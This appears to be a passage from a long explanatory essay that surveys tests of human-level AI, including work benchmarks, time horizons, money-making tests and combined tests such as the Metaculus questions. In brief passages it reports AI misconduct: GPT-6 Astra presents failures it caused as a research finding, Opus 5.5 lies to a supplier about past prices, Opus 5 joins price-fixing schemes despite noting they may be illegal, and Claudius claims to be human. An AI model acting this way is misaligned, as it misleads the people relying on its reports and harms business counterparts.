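GDPval, from OpenAI, and APEX-Agents, from the recruitment company Mercor, cover work closer to an ordinary office job. Experts wrote the tasks for both. GDPval's tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, include preparing a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and one of its tasks is to determine whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law.

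Brand and Burnham compared the two with the RLI in February 2026.

| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Usual result | Designs, video, audio, 3D models | Written answers | Documents and spreadsheets |
| Who judges | People | AI, using a checklist | People |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

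The 74% is GPT-5.2 Pro's combined rate of wins and ties. Experts preferred its work to a professional's in 60% of comparisons, rated the two equal in 14%, and preferred the professional's in 26%. In the same month, the best agent completed 4% of the RLI's projects. Models handle text and spreadsheets much better than pictures and video, and GDPval's tasks are also shorter. A single figure for how much remote work AI can do therefore means little without a description of the work it covers.

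Head-to-head comparisons also don't show how bad the losses are. A spreadsheet with an ugly layout and one with an invented price may both lose to the professional's and count the same in the score, but only the invented price would get an employee into serious trouble.

Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 30% score on APEX-Agents. The task writers revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so a model may do better on ordinary work in the same professions. An AI judge marks the answers, but this is less worrying than in the RLI because the judge only has to check written answers for particular facts.

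All of these scores predate the leading models of late 2026, and the newer GDPval results mostly compare models with one another. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer assignments. Another version, run by Artificial Analysis, rates models using Elo, the system that ranks chess players by their game results. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5 on the updated version. Neither comparison shows whether any of these models works as well as a person.

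### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon, at which it succeeds four times in five, is always shorter. Both refer to human working time, so a model with a three-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a three-hour task.

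METR's curve has the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. In METR's first results, from March 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of a little under an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. When p = 0.8, (t/h)ᵇ is 1/4. The 80% horizon was also about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so b must be about 1.

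Horizons have grown a lot since then, but the same curve shows why a long 50% horizon falls well short of what an employer needs. If b is still 1, a model that succeeds at half of eight-hour tasks succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and 95% of 25-minute tasks, and it reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. Few managers would keep an employee who failed at one in five of their two-hour tasks. The five-minute figure is the least certain, because a few faulty tasks in the test can change it considerably.

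A horizon measured on software may also be a poor guide to other remote work. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI's projects by how long they had taken professionals, the models' success rates did not fall as the projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. AI can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but it cannot do some things that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a fast-moving game. An eight-hour horizon in programming is therefore no reason to expect a model to complete a day of a video editor's work.

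### What a single brief leaves out

Brand and Burnham argued in February 2026 that even very high scores on the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not show that AI could automate a whole digital profession. In all three, the AI reads one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one set of results. They expected instead that, once AI scored that high, employees would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning them, delegating them to AI and checking the results, as many programmers already did.

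AI has improved greatly since February, but higher scores do not answer their objection, which is to the design of the tasks. In a real job, for instance, the instructions change. A client may ask for a cheerful advertisement, dislike the first draft and realize they wanted a dignified one. The RLI's tasks begin after such changes have been made. The freelancer who finished the project supplied the brief, and the researchers went back to ask for anything missing.

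This can also put the AI at a disadvantage. The freelancer may have shown the client a draft and corrected it, while the AI has to satisfy the client on the first attempt. It is hard to know which effect is larger without a trial that lets both ask questions.

These tests also leave out colleagues. A remote employee has to work out who knows the answer to a question and notice when two managers have asked for incompatible things. APEX-Agents adds some office clutter, with duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients, but the AI has nobody to ask about them.

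Separate tasks also cannot show whether an AI learns on the job. An employee who has to ask in their first week where the company keeps its sales figures should not have to ask again in their tenth. A language model normally does not change as it works, so it depends on notes or saved files to carry anything over to the next task. Most of these tests never require it to carry anything over, because every task starts afresh. This may be the most serious omission for Altman's version, since he thought that learning new work was a large part of what makes a person worth hiring.

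Finally, an employee is responsible for what happens after they hand in their work. Suppose an agent completes two tasks every working day for six months, about 250 in all, and in 1% of them makes a serious mistake that nobody notices. Its chance of avoiding such a mistake for all six months is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. People make serious mistakes too, but they are often still there when the consequences appear, and can remember what they did and fix the problem. Experiments in which AI runs a small shop for weeks come closer to testing this responsibility, although they measure success mainly by profit.

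### Epoch's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI has run the closest thing to a trial on a real employer's work. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye tested AI on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including designing graphics and planning research projects (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The trial covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, and Epoch marked their work against the standards it applies to its employees.

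The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average. But a task counts as automated only if a model meets all of its standards, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The difference between meeting some standards and completing a task is like the difference between automating some tasks and automating a whole job in the employment test.

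The models did best when the task was clearly defined, as in programming and data analysis. They did worse when they had to use judgement or infer what was wanted from examples. For instance, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics, but the model still produced a chart with too much information.

In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This mistake is more worrying than a poor logo, which a client can see is poor, because a colleague who trusted the result might have built months of research on it.

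Hong and colleagues do not report how often Epoch accepts a first draft from its own staff. Most organisations revise their employees' drafts, so "rejected or revised" is a harsh standard unless people usually meet it. Epoch is also a small research group, and 11 of its tasks can't represent remote work in general.

Epoch's list of tasks also changes as AI improves. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks helps show what AI still can't do. But if Epoch removes every task that AI masters, the average score will understate how much of Epoch's work AI has taken over. Nilsson's test would have the same problem if it counted only the jobs that people still hold.

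Epoch has since repeated the trial with newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the model that completed 99 of the RLI's projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees. The two results are compatible because a freelancer's brief specifies what the client wants, while Epoch's staff often have to work that out for themselves.

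## Earning a degree, earning money and combined tests

Short assignments cannot show whether an AI can learn a new subject or job from scratch. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who co-wrote the paper by Adams and colleagues, proposed a test that takes years and consists mostly of learning. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 to see whether it can make $1 million. Other researchers and forecasters have combined several tests so that a machine with only one skill cannot pass.

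### The robot college student

In Goertzel's test, a machine enrols at a university, passes the same classes as human students, and obtains a degree, according to Wikipedia. Universities already have standards for judging students, so the pass mark is unusually clear, and their examiners usually have nothing to gain from the machine's success. A degree also takes several years, and later courses build on earlier ones, so a student who has forgotten the first year will struggle in the third.

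Japan's National Institute of Informatics started the Todai Robot project in 2011, aiming to get an AI into the University of Tokyo by March 2022. One version scored 511 out of 950 on a standard entrance test, compared with a national average of 416, according to Digital Trends' *Robots can now get into college, surpassing human scores on standardized tests*. But according to UCLA Faculty Association (2016), the researchers gave up on that goal in 2016 because the system could not properly process certain kinds of question and that year's score was still too low for admission.

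Language models have since gone much further, and Wikipedia's article says they can pass degree-level exams without attending the classes. But a degree can also include work that exams leave out, such as laboratory work, seminars, group projects and a dissertation on a question that the student has to find.

Exams are also weaker evidence of learning when a language model takes them. A student who passes organic chemistry in June has usually learnt it since September, so the pass is good evidence that the student can learn. A language model has probably been trained on several chemistry textbooks, so it might have passed the same exam before the course began. To measure learning, examiners could test the model before and after the course, or teach it material that was unpublished when its training ended.

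Professional exams have a similar gap. MediaPost's *Robot Completes College Course* mentions a robot that scored well above the pass mark on China's national medical licensing exam. That score alone would not have been enough for it to treat patients, because the exam is only one part of how a doctor qualifies.

A robot called Bina48 came closer to being a student in 2017, when it completed a course on the philosophy of love at Notre Dame de Namur University in California. MediaPost reports that it did all the assignments, joined class discussions over Skype and took the exam. However, according to Axios' *This robot went to college*, it started with "mind files" containing the general knowledge any student would have and information about the course. William Barry, who taught the course, said that Bina48 updated these files during the semester. He also hoped the robot would ease students'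 fears about AI, so he was hardly a neutral examiner. Bina48 also completed only one course, while an American bachelor's degree usually requires about forty.

The main weakness of Goertzel's test is that degrees vary so much. A machine could earn an online history degree by reading and writing alone, but nursing or chemistry would require hands and a lot of supervised practice. If the machine's makers can choose the subject, they will presumably choose one that suits it. The test would be harder to exploit if someone else chose the subject, or if the machine had to take courses in several faculties.

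### Suleyman's $100,000

Suleyman proposed a "modern Turing test" in 2023. The AI gets $100,000 and has to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", as quoted in ACS's *A new Turing Test should see if AI can make money*. It has to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing, with minimal human oversight. It also has to work out what to make, which a client's brief specifies in the Remote Labor Index.

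Suleyman said he wanted to know whether the machine could have a meaningful effect on the world, not whether it was intelligent "as such". He called this ability "artificial capable intelligence" and distinguished it from AGI. In June 2023 he expected an AI to pass the test within two years (Fortune, *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, 2023). In January 2026 he still described it as the next milestone and added that the AI must make the money "legally" (Agarwal, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, 2026), so he evidently did not think any AI had passed by then.

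Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead, Long Live the Turing Test* (2023) objects that most people would fail this test, and that a spreadsheet script could pass it by picking mutual funds and waiting. The script would miss the deadline, because at a return of 7% a year, $100,000 would take 34 years to become $1 million. But the objection about people is correct. Very few can multiply their money by ten in a few months, so failing is almost no evidence of whether an AI is at human level.

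A pass can also come from luck. An AI that ignored the retail rule and bet the whole $100,000, at fair odds, on an event with a 10% chance would end up with $1 million one time in ten. If ten developers each tried this once, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and we would hear only about the successes. Staking everything on one risky product is similar, so a single success would not prove much even under the original rules.

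Betting may already have produced the required profit. A developer at the forecasting start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* recounts what is almost certainly the same story, told by a founder who credited his AI. Along the way, the account must have grown from $100,000 or less to at least $1 million. If the AI really made the decisions, that would satisfy the short version of the test that Suleyman gave in 2026, but not the 2023 version, because nobody designed, made or sold a product.

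Skill probably played a part, since AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a forecasting tournament that ended in September 2026. But profit did not follow skill closely. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth, had made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June. Preseen did not make the top five, yet its developer's return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. The amount of risk each took, along with luck, presumably explains the difference better than forecasting skill does.

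### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, reduces the effect of luck in *Vending-Bench 2* by averaging the scores from several runs. In each run, an agent operates a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the bank balance at the end. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. If it cannot pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

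The table gives results from September 2026, mostly from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |

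All six models multiplied their money by more than the factor of ten that Suleyman wanted. This is much easier starting with $500 than with $100,000, because one vending machine would earn hardly any more if its owner had the larger sum.

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 rather than measuring what people earned running the machine, and a real shopkeeper might make much less. Without human results, the benchmark can rank models but can't show which of them, if any, are at human level.

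The balances also leave out the cost of the AI, which is $810 for a year's run with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs reduces Astra's lead from about $1,090 to about $380, well within the margin of roughly $1,070 that Andon Labs gives for Astra's average.

According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding low prices. Weaker models are often too trusting. GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that turned out to have closed and bought soda at $2.40 a can, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

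Some of the stronger models cheat. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six games in which it competed with other models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised that price-fixing could break American antitrust law but later moved towards similar arrangements. Under Suleyman's 2026 wording, money made this way would not count.

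It is unclear whether cheating earns models more money. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models earned more. But GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest score, never lied. Opus 5 paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds over those six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

The ranking also doesn't match other measures of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 is one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra on a general index of AI ability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), but it made 40% less money. Fable 5.1 did as well as Astra on the office tasks of Epoch's staff but made about a third as much. Running a vending machine evidently depends on something these other tests don't measure, which could be a general ability to stay organised for a year or little more than a willingness to haggle.

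### Real machines and real shops

In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic put an AI agent called Claudius in charge of a real vending business at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius lost money at first. Claudius let employees talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic thought the model was behaving like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

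The business later made a profit and expanded to New York and London. By then it had a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and two extra agents, one to design merchandise and one to act as chief executive. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that nobody can tell which of these changes helped, because they were made at the same time.

The improvement also depended on well-meaning customers. In December 2025 a similar system with $1,000 ran a kiosk in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, where reporters set out to manipulate it. It gave away its whole stock and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters looked for weaknesses, as interrogators do in a Turing test, and found failures that ordinary customers might not have.

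The closest trial to Suleyman's test began in April 2026, when Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna the same starting sum, $100,000. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, chooses the stock, sets the prices and manages the human staff. After five months it had just over $60,000 left. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI alone had cost about the same amount, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

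The true loss is probably larger. Luna's balance fell by $40,000 and the shop took in $20,000, so about $60,000 went out. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500, and the AI cost another $20,000. That leaves about $2,500 for stock and the wages of two full-time employees, so Andon Labs must be paying for some of this separately.

Luna makes mistakes that most shopkeepers would not. It priced a $25 book at $48. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs has had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

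The staff probably make Luna look more capable than it is. Carson sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), he said he felt almost as if he ran the shop himself and the AI just had a checklist. He also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

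### What profit measures

A shop can fail even with a good manager, and Luna's losses don't show how a person would have done with the same premises, rent and budget. A better test would give a human manager a similar shop and compare the two, ideally in several places, since one pair of shops could differ by luck.

Demand can also change while the manager stays the same. Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in May 2026, run by another agent, Mona, and took 10,000 kronor (about $1,070) in the first week. By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Mona had made some odd decisions, such as ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, but the early sales must have owed a lot to curiosity about a café run by an AI, which no manager can sustain for long.

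Profit from one business is therefore a poor measure of intelligence. It is more informative when several agents face the same market many times, as in Vending-Bench, but only if the simulated market resembles a real one. An agent's mistakes are often more useful than its final balance. For example, an agent that forgets a policy it wrote while running a shop has a memory problem, whether or not the shop makes money.

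### Marcus's battery of events

Each of these proposals relies on a single kind of achievement, which Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher, argued was a mistake. After the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test in 2014, Marcus suggested a test in which a program would watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, such as why a character had considered having someone killed. He then worked with the AI researchers Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso on a replacement for the Turing test, and about 50 researchers met in Texas in January 2015 to discuss it.

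Marcus (2017), in *Am I Human?*, describes a proposed competition with several events, because no single test can measure intelligence any more than one event can measure athletic ability. The events included Winograd schemas, which are pronoun puzzles that require common sense, and questions about images, video, audio and text. A robot would also follow instructions to build something from parts, as people do with flat-pack furniture, and programs would take the same science exams as schoolchildren.

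In 2016 the best of four systems answered 58% of 60 Winograd questions correctly, and the pass mark was 90%. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%, and with only 60 questions the difference could easily be due to chance. A program called Aristo averaged 75% on science questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, but only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

Two of these events are now of little use as tests. Language models do well on Winograd questions, and some can pass degree-level exams, which are much harder than primary-school science. Building from parts is still a serious challenge, and a robot that can fold towels in a stranger's house may be unable to work out where each screw goes.

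Marcus did not say how many events a machine must win, so the battery has no overall pass mark. Some researchers at the meeting also proposed rules for the events. Stuart Shieber wanted awards to go only to systems that others could examine and reproduce, which would exclude most of the leading models of 2026 because their developers keep them secret. The rule is reasonable for a scientific prize, but not for finding out whether human-level AI exists.

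### The Metaculus questions

The forecasting site Metaculus went further than Marcus and set a pass mark for every part. In both of its questions about when a general AI system will appear, a single system has to meet all four requirements. The easier question, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, uses tasks that a typical college-educated person could supposedly do easily. The stricter one, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies, covers tasks that at least some people can do.

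| Kind of task | Easier question | Stricter question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and common sense | 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions | At least 75% in every subject of a 57-subject multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average |
| Maths or programming | The 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages | 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt |
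| Acting in an environment | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions |

A system built for only one of the tasks, such as solving programming problems or assembling a car, would fail the others, including a two-hour conversation about anything the judge likes. Developers could still connect four specialist programs behind a selector, so Metaculus requires a single "unified" system, which should be able, for example, to explain its exam answers or describe its progress as it builds the car. This requirement is a sensible guard against the loophole in Nilsson's employment test, though a language model that calls on specialist programs could probably give such explanations too.

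On the stricter question, language models passed the 90% average on the exam in 2024, and interview-level programming is much easier than the software work that agents now do. The conversation and car requirements are the main obstacles, because GPT-5 has passed Turing tests of only fifteen minutes and robots in 2026 still struggle with unfamiliar objects and fine work with their hands.

The stricter question was still open on 15 March 2026, when its about 1,800 participants forecast a date of September 2032, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki. That forecast predates GPT-6 Astra and the large household robot trials of the autumn, either of which could reasonably make the forecast date earlier.

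### How one part can decide the result

If a machine must pass every part of a combined test, a flaw in one part can make it fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Suppose each of four parts has an independent 5% chance of a flaw that makes it impossible to pass. The chance that at least one part has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

The easier Metaculus question has several possible flaws. The Loebner contest ended in 2019, so no machine can win the Silver Prize and someone has to decide what counts as an equivalent test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this was the hardest of the four parts because it is the only one with an opponent. The maths part allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Large language models learn from so much text that they have probably seen many more, so a model could get every question right and still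 break the rule. The 75th percentile is also a strange choice for a task that a typical person should find easy, since by definition most test-takers score below it.

When a combined test includes a Turing test, that part needs its own pass mark, which can be surprisingly low. In another Metaculus question, about long adversarial Turing tests, the machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans and one machine, the machine passes if half the judges pick a human as the most likely impostor. The other half could all identify the machine correctly, three times as many as would be expected from guessing. The Kurzweil–Kapor bet is stricter because the computer must also match or beat at least two of three humans in the median ranking.

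A combined test can also be too easy. A system might meet every requirement of the stricter Metaculus question and still be unable to learn anything new. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises this possibility. Its traders put the chance that the question will prove too weak at 76%, but there were very few of them and they bet play money.

Published exams and programming problems make this more likely. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* points out that when developers know the test set, they adjust their models to it, at least indirectly. It recommends having a judge design work tasks that neither the AI nor the human it is compared with has seen. Metaculus could not easily do this, because forecasters need to know exactly what they are predicting.

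A less drastic change would be to score a combined test like a decathlon, in which athletes earn points for each event and can make up for a bad one. One faulty part of the test could then not block a pass. But a machine excellent at exams and programming might collect enough points to pass without being able to pick up a screwdriver, so testers would still need a minimum score for each part, set low enough that a few flawed questions could not decide the result.

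## What the tests have in common and what passing shows

Anyone who combines several tests has to decide how much a pass on each one is worth. The table compares the main proposals.

| Test | What the tester observes | Who judges | Human help allowed | Pass mark | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Typed conversation | An average interrogator | A program or prompt written beforehand | Interrogators err as often as in the man–woman game; in practice, about 50% | Passed in games of up to 15 minutes, with a persona |
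| Coffee test | A robot making coffee in an unseen home | The householder | Answers to its questions, but no physical help | None set; Hall's ten-year-old would succeed in most homes | Not passed; robots have made coffee or done chores in unseen homes, but not both |
| Employment test | Ordinary paid jobs | Not specified | Not specified | None in 2005; later, around 80% of jobs | Not passed; software alone could do at most 8 of 22 sample jobs |
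| Remote-worker test | Months of work at a computer | An employer | What a new employee would get | As good as a competent person; for some forecasters, 99% of remote jobs | Never run in full; the best agent completed 41% of a set of freelance projects |
| Robot college student | University courses | University examiners | The same teaching as other students | A degree | Models pass degree-level exams, which are only part of a degree |
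| Suleyman's test | Selling products online | The bank balance | Minimal oversight | $100,000 becomes $1 million in a few months | No known pass under the full rules |
| Stricter Metaculus question | Conversation, exam, programming, model car | Judges and answer keys | Written instructions for the car | All four parts | Open; the conversation and the car are the main obstacles |

The Turing test is the only one that AI has clearly passed, and only in fairly short games. It is also the one that depends most on a judge's impression. Most of the others produce a result that anyone can inspect for mistakes, such as a cup of coffee, a building plan or a bank balance.

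Turing, Hall and Nilsson all left their pass marks vague, so people can dispute a result by disputing the mark.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers often study things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it by how well a score supports the claims people make from it. A result can therefore be valid for one claim but not another. GPT-4.5's win rate is good evidence that it can pass for a human stranger in a five-minute chat, but much weaker evidence that it is as intelligent as a person.

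Bean and colleagues list several ways to check a test's validity. One is to ask whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability, which a single chore like making coffee does not. Another is to ask how closely the test resembles the real setting. A trial period in an actual job resembles it closely, but a chat with a stranger does not, unless talking with strangers is the ability we care about.

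If all the tests in the table measured a single human-level ability, a system that did well on one should do well on the others. But Zhang and colleagues found hardly any relation between how well a system passed as human and its scores on standard measures of AI performance. Either some of these tests are poor or, as Bridgman might have suspected, "human-level" covers more than one ability.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general factor in intelligence. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting this research. The research does not transfer easily to machines, though. Language models' benchmark scores are also correlated, but Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the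 dominant factor behind them appears to be mostly a proxy for model size. Larger models do tend to be more capable, but a factor that mainly reflects size is poor evidence of a general ability like the one psychologists infer in people.

Few AI benchmarks come with much evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 53% of the articles offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 32% included a comparison with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are rough because the reviewers agreed only moderately. The best Turing-test studies look good by comparison, because they include human witnesses and report how uncertain their results are.

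### From "it passed" to "it is human-level"

Getting from GPT-4.5's win rate to human-level AI takes several steps, and the evidence becomes weaker along the way.

The result has to hold for other interrogators, and the model has to win through conversational skill, not because the interrogators were careless. The controlled studies largely settled both points, although Zhao and colleagues showed that people can miss clues that a simple classifier catches. The model also has to sustain that skill, and nobody has shown that any model can do so for two hours.

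The last step, which takes conversation to represent the rest of what people can do, is the weakest. Turing thought it could because an interrogator can bring up almost any subject, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk and asked personal questions, so their games tested little of that range.

The employment test covers the jobs themselves, so we need to assume much less to get from a pass to "human-level", but it is also far more expensive to run. In general, the cheaper the test, the more we have to assume. This may be why the test with the most results is also the one whose results people dispute most.

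### Three readings of a pass

People can agree that a machine passed a test fairly and still disagree about what the pass shows. The most ambitious reading is that it is evidence of general intelligence. We usually make the same inference about people. If someone talks sensibly about Dickens, chess and the weather, we assume they could learn to run a shop. The inference works because these abilities go together in people, so its strength for a machine depends on whether they also go together in machines.

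A more modest reading is that the machine can replace a person in the role it was tested in. If an agent keeps a company's books for a year as well as a bookkeeper would, it can replace a bookkeeper, whatever happens inside it. Block's look-up table and Searle's Chinese room are not objections to this reading, because neither philosopher denied that the machine would give good answers. Suleyman wanted people to read his test roughly this way.

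On the modest reading, passing the Turing test shows only that a machine can take the place of a stranger in a short typed chat. That matters to anyone who meets people online, but an employer can learn very little from it.

For sociologists, a pass is also evidence about the judges and their social world. Harry Collins and others have used the imitation game for two decades to study human groups. An outsider tries to pass as a member of a community, and real members try to identify the outsider. Segersven and Henttonen explain that the result depends on how fluently the outsider talks and how well the members can tell members from outsiders. Passing takes skill, since an outsider normally needs a long time in a community to learn to talk as its members do. Segersven and Henttonen therefore think that Searle and Block underrated how much competence fluent conversation requires.

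On this view, a machine may pass in one community and do poorly in another. In a Turing test among rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

The judges' beliefs about AI also matter. Half of the Finnish judges began by looking at the language of the answers, which was the worst strategy. Judgments based mainly on language had an identification ratio of −0.35, where zero is chance, while those based on the known habits and limits of language models had a ratio of 0.29. The second figure comes from only 24 judgments and could be luck. The first is more secure, and it suggests that the same model could fail the test next year if Finns learn that chatbots can write colloquial Finnish.

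The sociological reading explains why results vary so much between groups of interrogators, but it has predicted them less well. Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to fail in Finnish, and it passed, though in only 36 games. Passing also depends on the machine, since ELIZA faced the same groups of interrogators as GPT-4.5 and won 23% of its games, compared with 73% for GPT-4.5.

### The claim that human-level AI is already here

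In February 2026 Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who come from philosophy, linguistics and data science. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) They answer yes, relying on the ambitious reading of what a pass shows.

They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their argument. They say there is no exact threshold, but that we can recognise clear cases, since people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator lacks it, however well it calculates. Like Turing in his reply to Jefferson, they argue that we judge other people's understanding by what they say and do, and should judge machines the same way.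 They add that no single test is decisive.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they use. The lowest, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Expert level requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that the leading language models had reached the first two levels, and argued that the third is more than we ask of any ordinary person.

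Much of the comment answers objections. It argues that language models don't need goals of their own to be intelligent, since the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only ever answered questions. It argues that they don't need bodies either, using the examples of Stephen Hawking and an alien who talks to us by radio. Models do state falsehoods confidently, but the comment replies that people have false memories and biases too. Models also need far more examples than a child does, but the comment compares this to chess, where a master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

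The reply about learning is the least convincing. Two chess masters of equal strength are equally good at chess even if one learned faster, but an employer who needs someone to learn a new job by next month has good reason to prefer the faster learner. Altman's version of the remote-worker test and Nilsson's "educable" systems both depend on learning, so this difference matters for both.

The reply about bodies has a different problem, which Daniel Story pointed out in a comment at Daily Nous. Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it a human-centred bias to require control of a body. If controlling a body is a cognitive task, their definition includes it. They could answer that "almost all" leaves room for an exception, but Hall would have called this a very large one. Hawking is also a doubtful example, since he learned about the world with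 a working body before he lost the use of it.

### Replies to the comment

There were three kinds of reply, some better than others. Some critics objected to the wording. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes the comment for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The distinction matters because many people use AGI to mean a machine that can do most paid work, and a system might be generally intelligent but unable to do that.

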